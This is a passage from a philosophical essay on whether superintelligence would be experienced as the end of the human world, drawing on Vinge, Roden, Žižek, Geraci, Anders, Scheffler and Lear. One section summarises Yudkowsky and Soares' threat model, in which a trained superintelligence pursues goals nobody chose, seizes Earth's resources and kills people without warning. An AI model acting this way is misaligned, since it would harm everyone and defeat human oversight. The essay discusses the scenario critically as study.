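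Damien Sullivan, on the same mailing list as Finney, thought that large companies already fitted this description. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he had heard, but a human chief executive makes decisions based on work that no one mind could do. Michael Lorrey argued that the Singularity was really a horizon, which would recede as people's own intelligence grew, so nobody would ever reach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might see it that way. But he thought that calling it a horizon presupposes that the same person arrives at the other end. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, but we wouldn't normally describe the child as the same embryo in a better state.

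By the end of the discussion, Hanson had concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to little more than the claim that superhumans would bring big changes. That is a bit harsh, but the strong claim held up poorly. It would have been a poor reason to expect the end of the human world in any case. For most of history, people have lived with plagues and weather they couldn't predict, and with gods whose motives they couldn't understand, and all of these had a place in their worlds.

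### Machines as descendants

Unlike Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec saw continuity between humans and their successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as our offspring, who would inherit from our minds what ordinary children inherit partly through genes. Much of what one human generation gives the next, such as language, skill and science, is already passed on outside the body, and machines could inherit all of it. Moravec expected them to leave home eventually, while biological humans faded away like aged parents. Vinge mentions a gentler scenario of Moravec's, in which old-style humans keep the Earth and competition is ruthless everywhere else.

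Moravec and Roden do not really contradict each other. Under Roden's concept of wide descent, the machines are also our descendants, but he thinks they could still break with us. Moravec offers the survival of a culture, which may not console someone who asks whether her own world is ending.

Ray Kurzweil goes further. He argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the machines would be part of us. People would add artificial parts to their brains and bodies bit by bit, until most of their thinking was no longer biological and the line between human and machine had lost its meaning. The resulting civilisation would still be human, he thought, because ours is the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. This makes continuity too cheap. If going beyond human limits is what makes us human, then no one could ever leave humanity by that route, whatever they turned into. Kurzweil's better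 argument is the gradualness. If each step is small and the person who takes it feels like herself the next morning, it is hard to say where the break would come. (Whether she would in fact be the same subject at the end is a separate problem.)

Hanson argues for continuity even if machines don't resemble us, because our biological descendants would also become alien to us, given enough time. In the 1998 debate, the post *Singularity* noted that most thoughtful people would accept this about descendants who had spent another billion years improving their technology. Vinge's claim seemed radical because he expected the change within decades. Hanson has since argued, similarly, that people who fear AI because its values may drift away from ours should fear the distant future in general, since human values have already drifted a long way.

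He is right that strangeness isn't peculiar to machines. But in an ordinary line of descent, unlike in a fast transition, each generation brings up the next, recognises it despite complaining about it, and dies before it meets the really strange ones. A medieval nun would find present-day Amsterdam horrifying, but she never has to see it. If the same amount of change happened in fifteen years, the same people would see the world before and after. So the speed of the change probably matters more than its size in determining whether anyone experiences an end.

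### Does every thinker have to make sense to us?

Another philosophical argument holds that the break would be limited, whatever the machines were made of and however fast they came, because anything with thoughts must be interpretable by others. Roden sets out two versions of this argument in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* before attacking them.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that to believe something is to hold it true, and that nobody can do this without some grasp of the possibility of being mistaken. So a believer needs the concept of a belief. Having that concept means being able to attribute true and false beliefs to others, which requires a shared language. Davidson's example is a dog that knows its master is home. If the master is also president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we have no idea how to settle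 this without speech.

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, treats making a claim as a move in a social game of giving and asking for reasons. The players keep score of what each has committed herself to and what she is entitled to say. If you say that the scarf is red, you are committed to its being coloured, and I can hold you to that. A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things isn't playing, because it doesn't treat anything as following from what it says.

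If either of them is right, posthuman thinkers would have to use language, belong to a community and answer to reasons. Roden calls this view bounded posthumanism. The argument for it is that all agents must meet certain conditions, which we can discover by reflecting on our own case, so posthumans would have to meet them too. They might have very odd bodies, but we could in principle argue with them.

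Wolfendale's *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* (2018) takes a hopeful view of a related idea. It seeks to separate "rational" from "animal" in the Western definition of man as the rational animal. Language and technology form a system of their own, which has "formatted" our species for reasoning much as one formats a disk. Reason developed in humans but could one day exist without them. On this view, a machine that could justify its beliefs and actions would carry on the part of humanity most worth keeping, even if it shared nothing else with us.

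Roden's own view, unbounded posthumanism, sets no such limits in advance. One of his arguments for it, from the early abstract *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, is that Davidson shows at most that posthumans could be interpreted in principle, which doesn't mean that humans could interpret them.

His main argument against Brandom concerns where the rules of the game come from. Brandom accepts that language must have arisen among animals that didn't have it, so he has to explain how their behaviour could have contained a rule. But any stretch of behaviour fits endlessly many rules, a problem that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. If I have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, my sums fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule for "quaddition", which gives the same results for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else. Nothing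 I have done shows which rule I was following.

Brandom's solution is that a rule exists where others punish or refuse those who break it. A doorkeeper who lets in people with tickets thereby makes the ticket count as permission. Roden, following the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi and others, replies that the doorkeeper's behaviour is ambiguous too. Opening the door to a ticket holder fits the rule that ticket holders may enter, but it also fits the rule that anyone may enter, or that ticket holders born within five miles may. Defining the real rule as the one a competent interpreter would find leaves that interpreter unexplained, and until we know what kinds of interpreter are possible, "interpretable in principle" doesn't exclude much. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden extends the complaint to the philosopher Ray Brassier, who shares Wolfendale's project.

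The blog essay *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) offers a good defence, arguing that rules need only be definite enough. Regular behaviour rules out some readings of a rule, what people would do in other circumstances rules out more, and punishment rules out still more. More than one reading always remains, but that may be how rules really are. Judges apply the same law, which is settled enough for them to disagree about it but still leaves them something to decide. People would also discover the doorkeeper's five-mile rule as soon as someone from six miles away turned up with a ticket.

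This probably rescues Brandom's account of how we came to follow rules, but it doesn't show that every possible agent has to follow them. That would require the further premise that only participants in the game of reasons really act, which Roden notes would exclude almost all animals. A crow that bends wire to hook food out of a tube seems to act on purpose, even though it has never given anyone reasons for its actions.

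Roden's most extreme example is what he calls a hyperplastic agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. He assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but that nobody can deduce them from the physical facts. If so, a hyperplastic agent could never work out what it would believe or want after its next change. Words like "belief" and "desire" would be useless to it for planning and to us for understanding it. Roden admits that such a being may not be possible in a world like ours, and says he uses it as a warning, not a proof. The example also depends on his assumption about mind and body, which many philosophers reject.

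If there can be agents that we could never recognise as agents, we may be unable to tell a posthuman from a storm. Roden accepts this, and concedes that his thesis therefore gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. If nobody could identify a disconnection, it would be strange to claim that people "cannot but" experience it as the end of their world.

So Davidson and Brandom have not shown that posthuman minds must be intelligible to us, and Roden has not shown that alien ones are possible in practice. The most likely current candidates start out close to us because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. They can already give reasons and respond to ours, whether or not Brandom would count them as full participants. A harder case is a machine several generations later, designed by other machines that did not need humans to understand it. In Roden's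 view, even that machine would not be beyond us in principle. If humans have no essence, there is no fixed limit to what they could come to understand, and a good enough interface might let them follow it. But people who used such an interface might have to change a great deal, and other humans might then find them hard to talk to.

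## In what sense could it be called an apocalypse?

Žižek, who uses "Singularity" to mean minds joined through machines, calls it "apocalyptic in the complex meaning of the term". The Greek word *apokalypsis* means an uncovering, and the first verse of the Book of Revelation uses it to describe the book's contents. Because these include plagues, war and the end of the present world, people came to use "apocalypse" to mean destruction.

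In his 2022 essay, Žižek separates two senses of apocalypse, catastrophe and revelation. An earthquake could destroy a continent without revealing anything, and a religious vision needn't destroy anything. He still links the two, because a hidden truth may be so unlike what people believe that it shatters their world, and a catastrophe confronts people with something they had been ignoring. The link seems looser than that. The discovery that the earth goes round the sun was very strange, but most people who learned of it still had the same daily work to do. So anyone who calls the arrival of superintelligence an apocalypse, and means more than a disaster, has to say what it would reveal and who would be there to see it.

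### The ancient pattern and its modern copy

Biblical scholars define an apocalypse as a story in which a being from another world reveals to a human both a supernatural world and the future, including salvation at the end. The Jesuit scholar Felix Just quotes this working definition of the genre, which a group of scholars published in 1979. Some scholars later proposed adding that an apocalypse aims to explain its audience's present troubles and change their behavior. According to Bible Odyssey's *What Is an Apocalypse*, the definition covers parts of Daniel, 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch as well as Revelation. Collins (2016), in *The Genre Apocalypse Reconsidered*, conceded that genres have fuzzy edges and that some works fit the definition without being typical.

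Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, is more interested in the plot of these texts than in their form. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that the same plot reappears in popular books about robots, and he calls the result "Apocalyptic AI". On the ancient side he uses 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and Revelation. On the modern side he relies mainly on Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. These are the main parallels:

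| Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn and quick to forget, and then kill them |
| God will soon defeat evil, as he planned | Evolution and technology will soon defeat the body, and the outcome is inevitable |
| God sets up a new kingdom without evil | Machine minds live in a virtual world and spread across the universe |
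| People receive glorified bodies and live forever | People upload their minds and live forever as software |
| The dead rise | Detailed simulations bring back the dead |

Moravec wrote that the worst thing about death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Kurzweil argues that the coming transformation is inevitable because of what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. He is open about the religious side of this, describing his work as a "spiritual quest" and writing that we need a new religion. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, find that even the timetables match. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on earth for a thousand years before its final destruction, and the AI authors expect a technological paradise on earth before machines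 replace biological life.

Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity. He claims only that the wish for it grew out of a tradition that shaped Western culture, including its secular parts. Not every author he discusses fits the apocalyptic pattern. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

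The parallel also leaves out the uncovering of hidden knowledge. Kurzweil bases his predictions on charts of processing power, not on an angel's message. Vinge is even further from the genre, because he holds that we can't see past the Singularity. Moravec and Kurzweil do share with the ancient writers the story of a rescue, in which an intolerable condition ends and a better one begins.

Geraci contrasts all this with Japan. Shinto allows for spiritual power in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests often performed a ceremony when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he also denied that we can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In this setting, a robot can join the existing world without ending it. If so, Žižek's claim that people "cannot but" experience the posthuman as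 catastrophic may partly reflect where he and his readers grew up. The evidence is thin, however, because Geraci calls research on Japanese robotics and religion a first step, and because an industrial robot is much easier to accept than a superintelligence would be.

### Does a religious ancestry make a forecast false?

The origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for mathematical order in the motion of the planets partly because he believed God had put it there, and he correctly found that they move in ellipses.

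In 2010 Geraci mostly avoided the question of accuracy, arguing that these ideas matter because they affect funding and public debate, whether or not they are plausible. He went further in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), writing that the religious parallels cast doubt on the forecast because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He immediately granted that a measurable trend is better evidence than a vision, but objected that trends can't account for surprises and that exponential growth cannot last. These objections are reasonable, but they would be just as strong if Moravec's ideas had no religious ancestry, so the comparison with religion adds nothing to them.

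Geraci also made fun of the gap between godlike machines and the product Kurzweil's team at Google was then working on, which suggested quick replies to emails. By 2026 AI had solved Millennium Prize problems, which Aaronson recalled as one of the signs that sceptics once said would make them panic. The part of the forecast about machine intelligence has therefore held up much better than Geraci expected, though nobody has uploaded a human mind.

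That difference suggests Geraci's thesis is better used to identify claims where hope may have exceeded the evidence, such as eternal life and the return of the dead, which people wanted long before computers. The claim that machines will outthink us satisfies no such wish and rests on separate evidence. Kurzweil presents both kinds of claim together in his books, and a reader may take progress on one as support for the other.

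The designer and essayist Ruby Thelot draws a much stronger conclusion from the same resemblance. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, describes six stages that most stories of a violent end and a new age share:

1. The present world is corrupt.
2. A prophet warns of what is coming.
3. People go through a time of trials.
4. Humanity's survival is at stake.
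5. A higher power, or a last-minute discovery, intervenes.
6. Utopia follows.

Fears about AI follow the same stages, with the AI researcher as the saviour. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

This doesn't follow. One of Thelot's own examples of the fifth stage is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids are real, and if astronomers found one on course for Earth, their warning would go through most of the same stages. Thelot also builds the AI version of the story from people who disagree. The flawed body and the digital heaven come from optimists like Kurzweil, and the danger of extinction comes mostly from pessimists.

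Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. The list is good evidence that people can be certain about the end for bad reasons. But we can't infer much from it about whether humans will ever go extinct, because nobody would be left to record that a prediction of extinction had come true.

### What the Singularity would unveil

Žižek's version has a hidden truth about ordinary human life, though again there is no angel. In the 2019 text, he argues that our highest achievements depend on failure, death and the sexuality that goes with being mortal. We experience these limits as obstacles to a higher existence. But they also give us the idea of that existence, so if we remove them, we lose what they seemed to be blocking.

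Žižek's main example is language. Elon Musk has promised that people with brain implants could communicate by "consensual telepathy", without squeezing their thoughts into words. Musk assumes that the thought is already complete and that words damage it. Žižek replies that before I express a thought it is only a confused intention, and I find out what I wanted to say by saying it. Even when I look at a gun, much of what it means to me comes from the general word "gun".

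Žižek concedes that this doesn't defeat Musk's project, because a device that recorded everything in the mind could record the words too. So he adds a point from Hegel about children's drawings. Small children like to draw in colour, and older ones prefer a grey pencil. Hegel thought that giving up colour lets the child express something more abstract, so that a poorer medium can carry a richer meaning, though some educators take the change as a sign that school has crushed the child's creativity. In his essay for The Philosophical Salon, Žižek makes the related point that words always seem inadequate but also create the standard by which they fall short. On this view, a man who complains that no words could express his love would have no sense of something beyond words if he had never had words.

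The second example is desire. In the tradition of courtly love, a knight and his lady put off sex indefinitely, which is useless for reproduction but became a model of refined eroticism. Žižek asks what would happen if a machine skipped such detours and stimulated the pleasure neurons directly. The resulting orgasm might be stronger than any that bodies and seduction can produce, but he suspects that the person would experience it as a loss. He relies on Freud's account of melancholy, which separates the thing we desire from whatever makes us desire it. A melancholic person has the thing but no longer wants it. Similarly, a climber who takes a helicopter to the summit might get the view she had dreamed about for years and find that she no longer wants it.

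On Žižek's account, people who entered the Singularity would discover that the detours had made their goals worth reaching. Their view of the human past would also change, much as T. S. Eliot thought each really new work of art changes all the earlier ones.

One difficulty is that Žižek already knows this truth. If his argument is sound, anyone can learn it by reading him, without having their brain wired to a machine. The Singularity could at most make people feel what they might otherwise only believe. Geraci and Robinson note that an apocalypse is, strictly speaking, a text, and by that standard the term fits Žižek's article better than the event it describes.

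Žižek later raised a doubt of his own. In 2022 he asked whether an apocalypse in the full sense ever happens, or whether people construct the truth afterwards to make sense of a catastrophe. When the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell around 1990, some people thought that history had revealed liberal democracy as the best possible system. According to Žižek, the attacks of September 11, 2001 ended that dream. If he is right, the unveiling depends on survivors who are still able to interpret what happened to them. (Immanuel Kant's essay on the end of all things is about a related puzzle.)

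### Kingdom, no kingdom, or a second Fall

Žižek describes three possible outcomes of the Singularity in terms of the Fall, the story in Genesis of how Adam and Eve lost paradise. For Kurzweil and his followers, the Singularity undoes the Fall and begins a new kingdom. For cultural pessimists, it is an "apocalypse without kingdom", in which we lose what is properly human and get nothing in return. Žižek himself suggests a "Fall from the Fall".

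Žižek doesn't believe that there ever was a paradise, as PopMatters explains in a review of his book *Hegel in a Wired Brain*. People feel that something is missing from their lives, and this feeling makes them imagine an original state in which nothing was missing. Undoing the Fall therefore can't take anyone back there. It could only remove the feeling that something is missing, which keeps people talking to each other and wanting things.

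Žižek illustrates this with Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. Scottie loses Madeleine, the woman he loves, and then makes over another woman, Judy, to look like her. He discovers that Judy had been playing Madeleine from the start, so the woman he mourned never existed and he can't even keep his grief. In the last shot he stands on the edge of a tower, looking down, and viewers disagree about whether he is broken or cured. Žižek is similarly undecided about the Singularity. He expects it to bring a kind of suffering we can't guess at today, but also new hope, and he compares it to Kazimir Malevich's painting of a black square, which was a stage the artist went through before moving on to something else.

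In this third outcome the world of meaning disappears, but its absence can still be felt. Žižek uses a joke from the film *Ninotchka* to explain how an absence can matter. A customer orders coffee without cream, and the waiter apologises that he has no cream, only milk, and asks whether the customer would take it without milk instead. The coffee would be the same either way, but it would lack milk rather than cream.

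The joke also shows where the argument is weak. Coffee without milk differs from plain coffee only for someone who has milk in mind. The first people to enter the Singularity would remember courtship and clumsy conversation, and could miss them. People who had never known life outside it might not feel that anything was missing. Žižek considers whether this dimension would simply vanish, but rejects the idea, arguing that its disappearance "will continue to echo". This assumes what he needs to prove. He also thinks that the empty subject would survive to register the absence, which is a further claim. A second Fall is plausible for one generation, but he gives no good reason to expect it in the next.

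### Günther Anders and the end with nothing after it

"Apocalypse without Kingdom" is the title of a Cold War essay about nuclear weapons by the German philosopher Günther Anders (2019), published in English long after his death. He thought these weapons forced people to imagine a "naked apocalypse", a downfall with nothing after it, which almost nobody had needed to imagine before. Believers in progress expected the kingdom to arrive gradually, without an apocalypse. Communists expected both an apocalypse, in the form of a revolution, and a kingdom, in the form of a classless society. Even the Russian nihilists, who wanted to destroy God and all values, never doubted that the world would still be there afterwards.

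Anders's version is much bleaker than that of Žižek's cultural pessimists, who expect people to survive in a diminished form. After a total nuclear war there would be no survivors to learn from it. Anders adds that such a war would also affect the past, because everything people had done would be as if it had never happened once nobody was left to remember it. Among the usual scenarios for superintelligence, only sudden extinction resembles this, and even then the machine would remain. It might keep excellent records of us, but it is unclear whether that would count as remembering us.

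Some of Anders's critics thought his religious vocabulary gave a technical problem a false seriousness. He replied that the theologians had been the ones speaking in metaphors, because there had been no real threat of the end of the world until 1945. This is also an answer to Thelot, because a word can become literally true after a long history of false alarms.

Anders also warned against hearing "not yet" as "never". People tend to treat each year without a nuclear war as proof that they can live with the bomb. But anyone who keeps saying "not yet" can protect any prediction from the facts. As Anders recounts, early Christians also had to explain why the end had not come, and they presented the delay as part of the plan. Anders could say "not yet" honestly because the bombs existed and he could describe what they would do. People who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone are in a weaker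 position, because the machine does not exist yet and they have to argue both that it will and that nobody will control it.

### Would new limits replace the old ones?

Žižek's argument would be strongest if human achievements needed their limits permanently, as chess needs rules. But some achievements may need limits only to get started. A couple who fell in love through letters because they lived in different countries can go on loving each other after they move in together. Other limits, such as toothache, have enriched almost nobody, and few people think that parents loved their children more deeply when half of all children died young. Žižek gives no way to tell which limits are productive, so we can't assume that the ones a wired brain removes are productive.

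He would probably answer that speech and death are special because they affect everything else we do. He also distinguishes the wired brain from earlier inventions. Writing, the telegraph and the telephone each added a layer between people and so gave them new indirect ways to communicate, whereas a direct link between brains would remove those layers. This distinction is fair, and it makes the loss of some human achievements fairly likely, such as the love letter, which nobody would need to write to a person whose feelings they already shared.

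There might still be limits, however, including several new ones that Žižek himself describes. He imagines a sadist who shares the experience of the person he is torturing. The sadist might enjoy the victim's pain even more, or the clash between the two experiences might cause a breakdown. Žižek infers that shared experience must always have limits, and that there may be several conflicting Singularities instead of one. Somebody would also have to decide which experiences people share, and others would presumably resent the decision. Merged minds would still need energy, and their signals would still take time to travel. If two groups of merged minds could not understand each other, they would need something like diplomacy, and they might benefit from their misunderstandings as much as we do from ours.

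Žižek accepts part of this. He writes that something new will emerge, and insists only that it won't be human creativity with death and sex taken out. This claim is modest and plausible. It supports the end of *our* world much more strongly than it supports a catastrophe, because people can lose one source of meaning and find another. The argument doesn't establish whether they would find it soon enough to be spared the horror, which depends on how quickly the new limits began to matter to them.

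### Who gains from talk of the end?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, thinks the truth of such predictions is the wrong thing to argue about. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, he describes the prophecy as "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". Executives who warn that AI could destroy humanity, he argues, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a small group. Meanwhile, he says, governments worry about imaginary future systems and neglect the warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm already controls.

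Geraci's research gives this some support, at least for hopeful prophecies. In 2003 the American Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill it was debating, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on the field. Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy us serve the same interests as people who predict that it will save us, even when they are sincere.

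These critics may be right about who benefits from the warnings, but the warnings could still be true. AI companies' financial interest is a reason to check their claims against independent sources before believing them. The warnings would be more suspicious if they came only from people with something to sell, but O'Sullivan's own account includes philosophers and independent researchers who were writing about the danger long before there was much money in it.

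Two of O'Sullivan's supporting points are also weaker than they look. He says that predictions of human-level AI have always put it a couple of decades away, close enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held to account. By late 2026, however, forecasters such as Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion likely within about two years, soon enough for them to be held to account if they are wrong. O'Sullivan also argues that apocalyptic talk helps companies avoid regulation, but he complains that an American executive order placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models, and those duties came from the same apocalyptic fears.

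None of this undermines his positive proposals. He wants workers to have a say in the algorithms that manage them, citizens' assemblies with power over technologies like facial recognition, and a rule that developers must show a system is safe before they release it. As he points out, these proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects it within two years could support all of them, and would have an extra reason to support the safety rule.

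Thelot raises the political question of who would be saved, since apocalypses involve judgment as well as endings, and some people always remain outside the kingdom. Thelot suspects that uploaded minds and other escapes from the body would go to people who could afford them. This resembles the outcome Žižek considers most realistic, in which an upgraded elite rules over everyone else. In that case, the same event could be experienced as a kingdom by the wealthy few and as an apocalypse without kingdom by everyone else.

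## Can anyone live through the end of their own world?

To experience the Singularity as a kingdom, or as an apocalypse without one, people would have to be there once it had happened. Žižek doubts that they would be. He does not spell out the general dilemma behind this doubt, but one can reconstruct it:

1. To experience the end of her world, a person must outlast it and still grasp what she has lost.
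2. If nobody outlasts it, nobody experiences the end.
3. If somebody does outlast it, she needs memories, words and standards from the old world to grasp what she has lost. Part of that world therefore remains.
4. So nobody can experience the complete end of her own world.

The dilemma doesn't apply to partial endings or to the end of other people's worlds. A soldier can watch the destruction of a city he has never lived in, and an emigrant can lose nearly everything she cares about and know exactly what she has lost. The third step is also open to doubt, because people can remember a world that no longer exists. The second step is much harder to deny, and philosophers have defended versions of it since antiquity.

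### Epicurus, Wittgenstein and Kant

The Greek philosopher Epicurus wrote to his pupil Menoeceus that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not present, and once death is present we no longer exist. He meant this as a comfort. He thought everything good or bad for us comes through sensation, which the dead don't have. He also thought it foolish to dread death, since something that doesn't hurt when it arrives gives us no reason to suffer while we wait.

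The argument is strongest as a claim about experience. Nobody will experience being dead, though people do experience dying, sometimes for months. Whether something can be bad for people who never feel it is a separate question. The advice about waiting is weaker, because it assumes that the only thing to fear about an end is how it will feel. A father with young children can dread his death without expecting to feel anything afterwards.

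Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that death is not an event in life. He compared life to the visual field, which has no visible edge, because to see the edge we would also have to see something beyond it. He added that at death the world does not change but stops. "World" here means the world as it exists for one person, so one ends whenever anybody dies. The shared world that Žižek has in mind outlasts any one person. When an old woman dies in a village, her neighbours remain to bury her and to say what the village has lost.

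In *The End of All Things* (1794), Immanuel Kant examined the saying that a dying person passes from time into eternity. He argued that if eternity is just time that goes on forever, the saying is empty, because the person never leaves time. It must therefore mean that time stops and the person continues to exist. But we can't compare this continued existence with any length of time, and we can only say what it is not.

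Later in the essay, Kant explains why nobody could live such a life in any way we would recognise. In Revelation, an angel swears that there will be time no longer. Without time nothing can change, and a mind in which nothing changes can't think, since reflection takes time. Kant concludes that this existence would seem the same as annihilation to a being like us. He thinks this is why people imagine the blessed singing the same hallelujah for ever and the damned repeating the same lament.

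He criticized mystics who hope to dissolve into God just as harshly. In a crude portrait of Daoism, he describes philosophers who sit in dark rooms with their eyes shut and try to feel their own nothingness. Anyone who feels it must still exist, so the exercise can't fully succeed. Žižek's shared awareness has the same problem, because a person who noticed herself dissolving into it would not yet have dissolved.

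Kant also asked why people expect an end at all, and part of his answer was that a world that never reached its purpose would seem to us like a play with no ending. *The idea of the end* (2021), an article on the essay, argues that he treats the end of all things as a cosmological idea of reason, his term for a thought about the world as a whole that no experience could match. People may therefore need the idea of an end even though they can't experience one.

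Kant's argument doesn't carry over unchanged to superintelligence, which would not stop time. People who lost the practices they live by could still compare their lives before and after the loss. That comparison would be impossible only if everyone died.

### Sudden extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so a superintelligence would probably end up with goals that nobody chose. It would use the Earth's matter and energy to pursue those goals, and people would die as a side effect or because they might interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people would lose any fight and might not even understand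 the weapons. A clever attacker would also have no reason to warn them. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky imagined that everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

Other versions are slower. The fictional scenario in the 2025 book includes an engineered disease, which people would have time to notice. But the one-second version, like Torres's machine that kills everyone without warning, would be a catastrophe that nobody had time to experience.

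The phrase "experienced as the end of the human world" could be read as a claim about what people would feel if they could somehow watch it happen, just as a poison can be bitter even if nobody ever tastes it. Read that way, the phrase describes what people care about now, which we could find out by asking them, rather than what the event would be like.

People can still experience the time before the event. Those who believe Yudkowsky and Soares already expect the human world to end, and they live with that expectation whether or not anyone experiences the end itself.

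### Living before the end

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks what such an expectation would do to people. He uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death, and argues that our present lives depend on it. Suppose you learn that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks you would lose interest in much of what you do. Someone working on a cancer cure that may take fifty years would see little point in going on. The effect might spread to novelists and historians, who contribute to traditions they expect others to continue, and perhaps even to people's enjoyment of food and music.

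The asteroid would also kill everyone you love who would have outlived you, and grief for them might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler removes this explanation with a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), where humans have become infertile and the youngest are in their twenties. Nobody dies early, so the only people missing are strangers who will now never exist. James's characters still fall into apathy, and Scheffler finds this believable. He infers that in some respects the arrival of these strangers matters more to us than our own survival. For example, people who know they will die still plant orchards, but they might stop if they knew that nobody would come after them.

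If Scheffler is right, people can lose part of their world just by learning that an end is coming, long before anything happens to them. Epicurus would then be wrong to treat dread of a painless ending as an empty worry, because the news makes the work people are doing today seem pointless.

In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Susan Wolf doubted that people would be right to lose heart. People already know that humanity will not last for ever, and hardly anyone stops work because of it. If a very distant end doesn't make our activities pointless, it is unclear why a nearer one should. Wolf thought that a last generation could still find it worthwhile to look after each other, and that art and music might be part of this.

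She seems right about concerts and friendship, which can be worth having even if nothing follows. Scheffler has the better case on cancer research, which mostly benefits people in the future. Neither has evidence about how people would feel. Scheffler's two endings are also certain, whereas forecasters disagree widely about superintelligence. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of dying out may keep planting orchards because people will probably be around to use them.

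### Could machines take the place of later people?

Suppose the infertile generation in James's novel built thinking machines that would carry on after the last human died. How much this consoled people would depend on why they had wanted successors. A cure for cancer would be of no use to a population without bodies, but a theorem needs only someone who can understand it and take it further, and a mathematician could reasonably hope that machines would do so. Machines that had learned from human writing might also know the songs of a small language better than most people do now.

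Moravec appeals to this kind of inheritance when he describes machines as our children. But later humans would take up the mathematician's theorem partly because they needed it, and a machine that could rediscover it in a millisecond would not need it. An heir also has to care about a tradition to carry it on. If the machines stored the songs but never played them, the tradition would end even though the recordings survived.

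Artificial successors could probably keep some present activities worthwhile, especially if they shared many of our tastes. A composer can be glad that strangers will hear her quartet in two hundred years, and it isn't obvious that those strangers have to be human, provided they can enjoy it. But artificial successors couldn't fulfil someone's wish for great-grandchildren.

### "After this nothing happened"

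Many peoples have lived through the end of a world, though nobody has lived through human extinction. The Crow of the northern Plains are a hard case for the dilemma. They hunted buffalo until the United States pressed them onto a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman. He said that the Crow lost heart once the buffalo were gone and never got it back, and that "after this nothing happened."

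*Calamity Theory* quotes a fable in which Friedrich Nietzsche had used almost the same words as Plenty Coups. In it, clever animals invent knowledge on a remote star and die when the star cools. Nietzsche wrote that when the human intellect is gone, "nothing will have happened". Nobody in the fable survives to say so, whereas Plenty Coups had been living on the reservation for decades when he spoke.

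In *Radical Hope*, Jonathan Lear (2006) asks what the chief's words could mean if they were literally true. He looks at what had counted as an event in Crow life, setting aside the obvious reading that the chief was depressed. A coup was an act of exceptional bravery against an enemy. A warrior might plant a special stick in the ground in front of the enemy to mark a line he would defend to the death. Lear explains that hunters who follow the herds have no fixed border, so they have to make their enemies recognise a new one wherever they go.

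On the reservation, Plenty Coups could still have pushed a stick into the ground, but nothing he did with it would have counted as planting a coup-stick. Lear gives the example of ordering a buffalo burger. If the last buffalo has died, a customer can still order the burger, but she can't have it. If restaurants no longer exist, nothing she says can count as ordering.

In a 2007 review for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Charles Taylor explains why this loss spread so far. He quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who found that both girls and boys were named after a famous man's exploits, and that people prayed mostly about war. If a boy can't become a warrior, it is unclear what his father should teach him or what it would mean for anyone to be brave. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." People still ate, married and quarrelled. But according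 to Lear, nothing happened, in the sense that they had lost the concepts they needed to make a story of these events.

Taylor thinks people in modern societies find the end of their own world hard to imagine because their lives have separate parts. If classical concerts disappeared, a violinist would suffer a serious loss, but she could still love her husband, belong to a church and earn money some other way. These separate parts protect people against the loss of one activity. They would protect people less if machines surpassed them at most skilled work within a few years, although the violinist would still have her husband.

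### What the critics of Lear say

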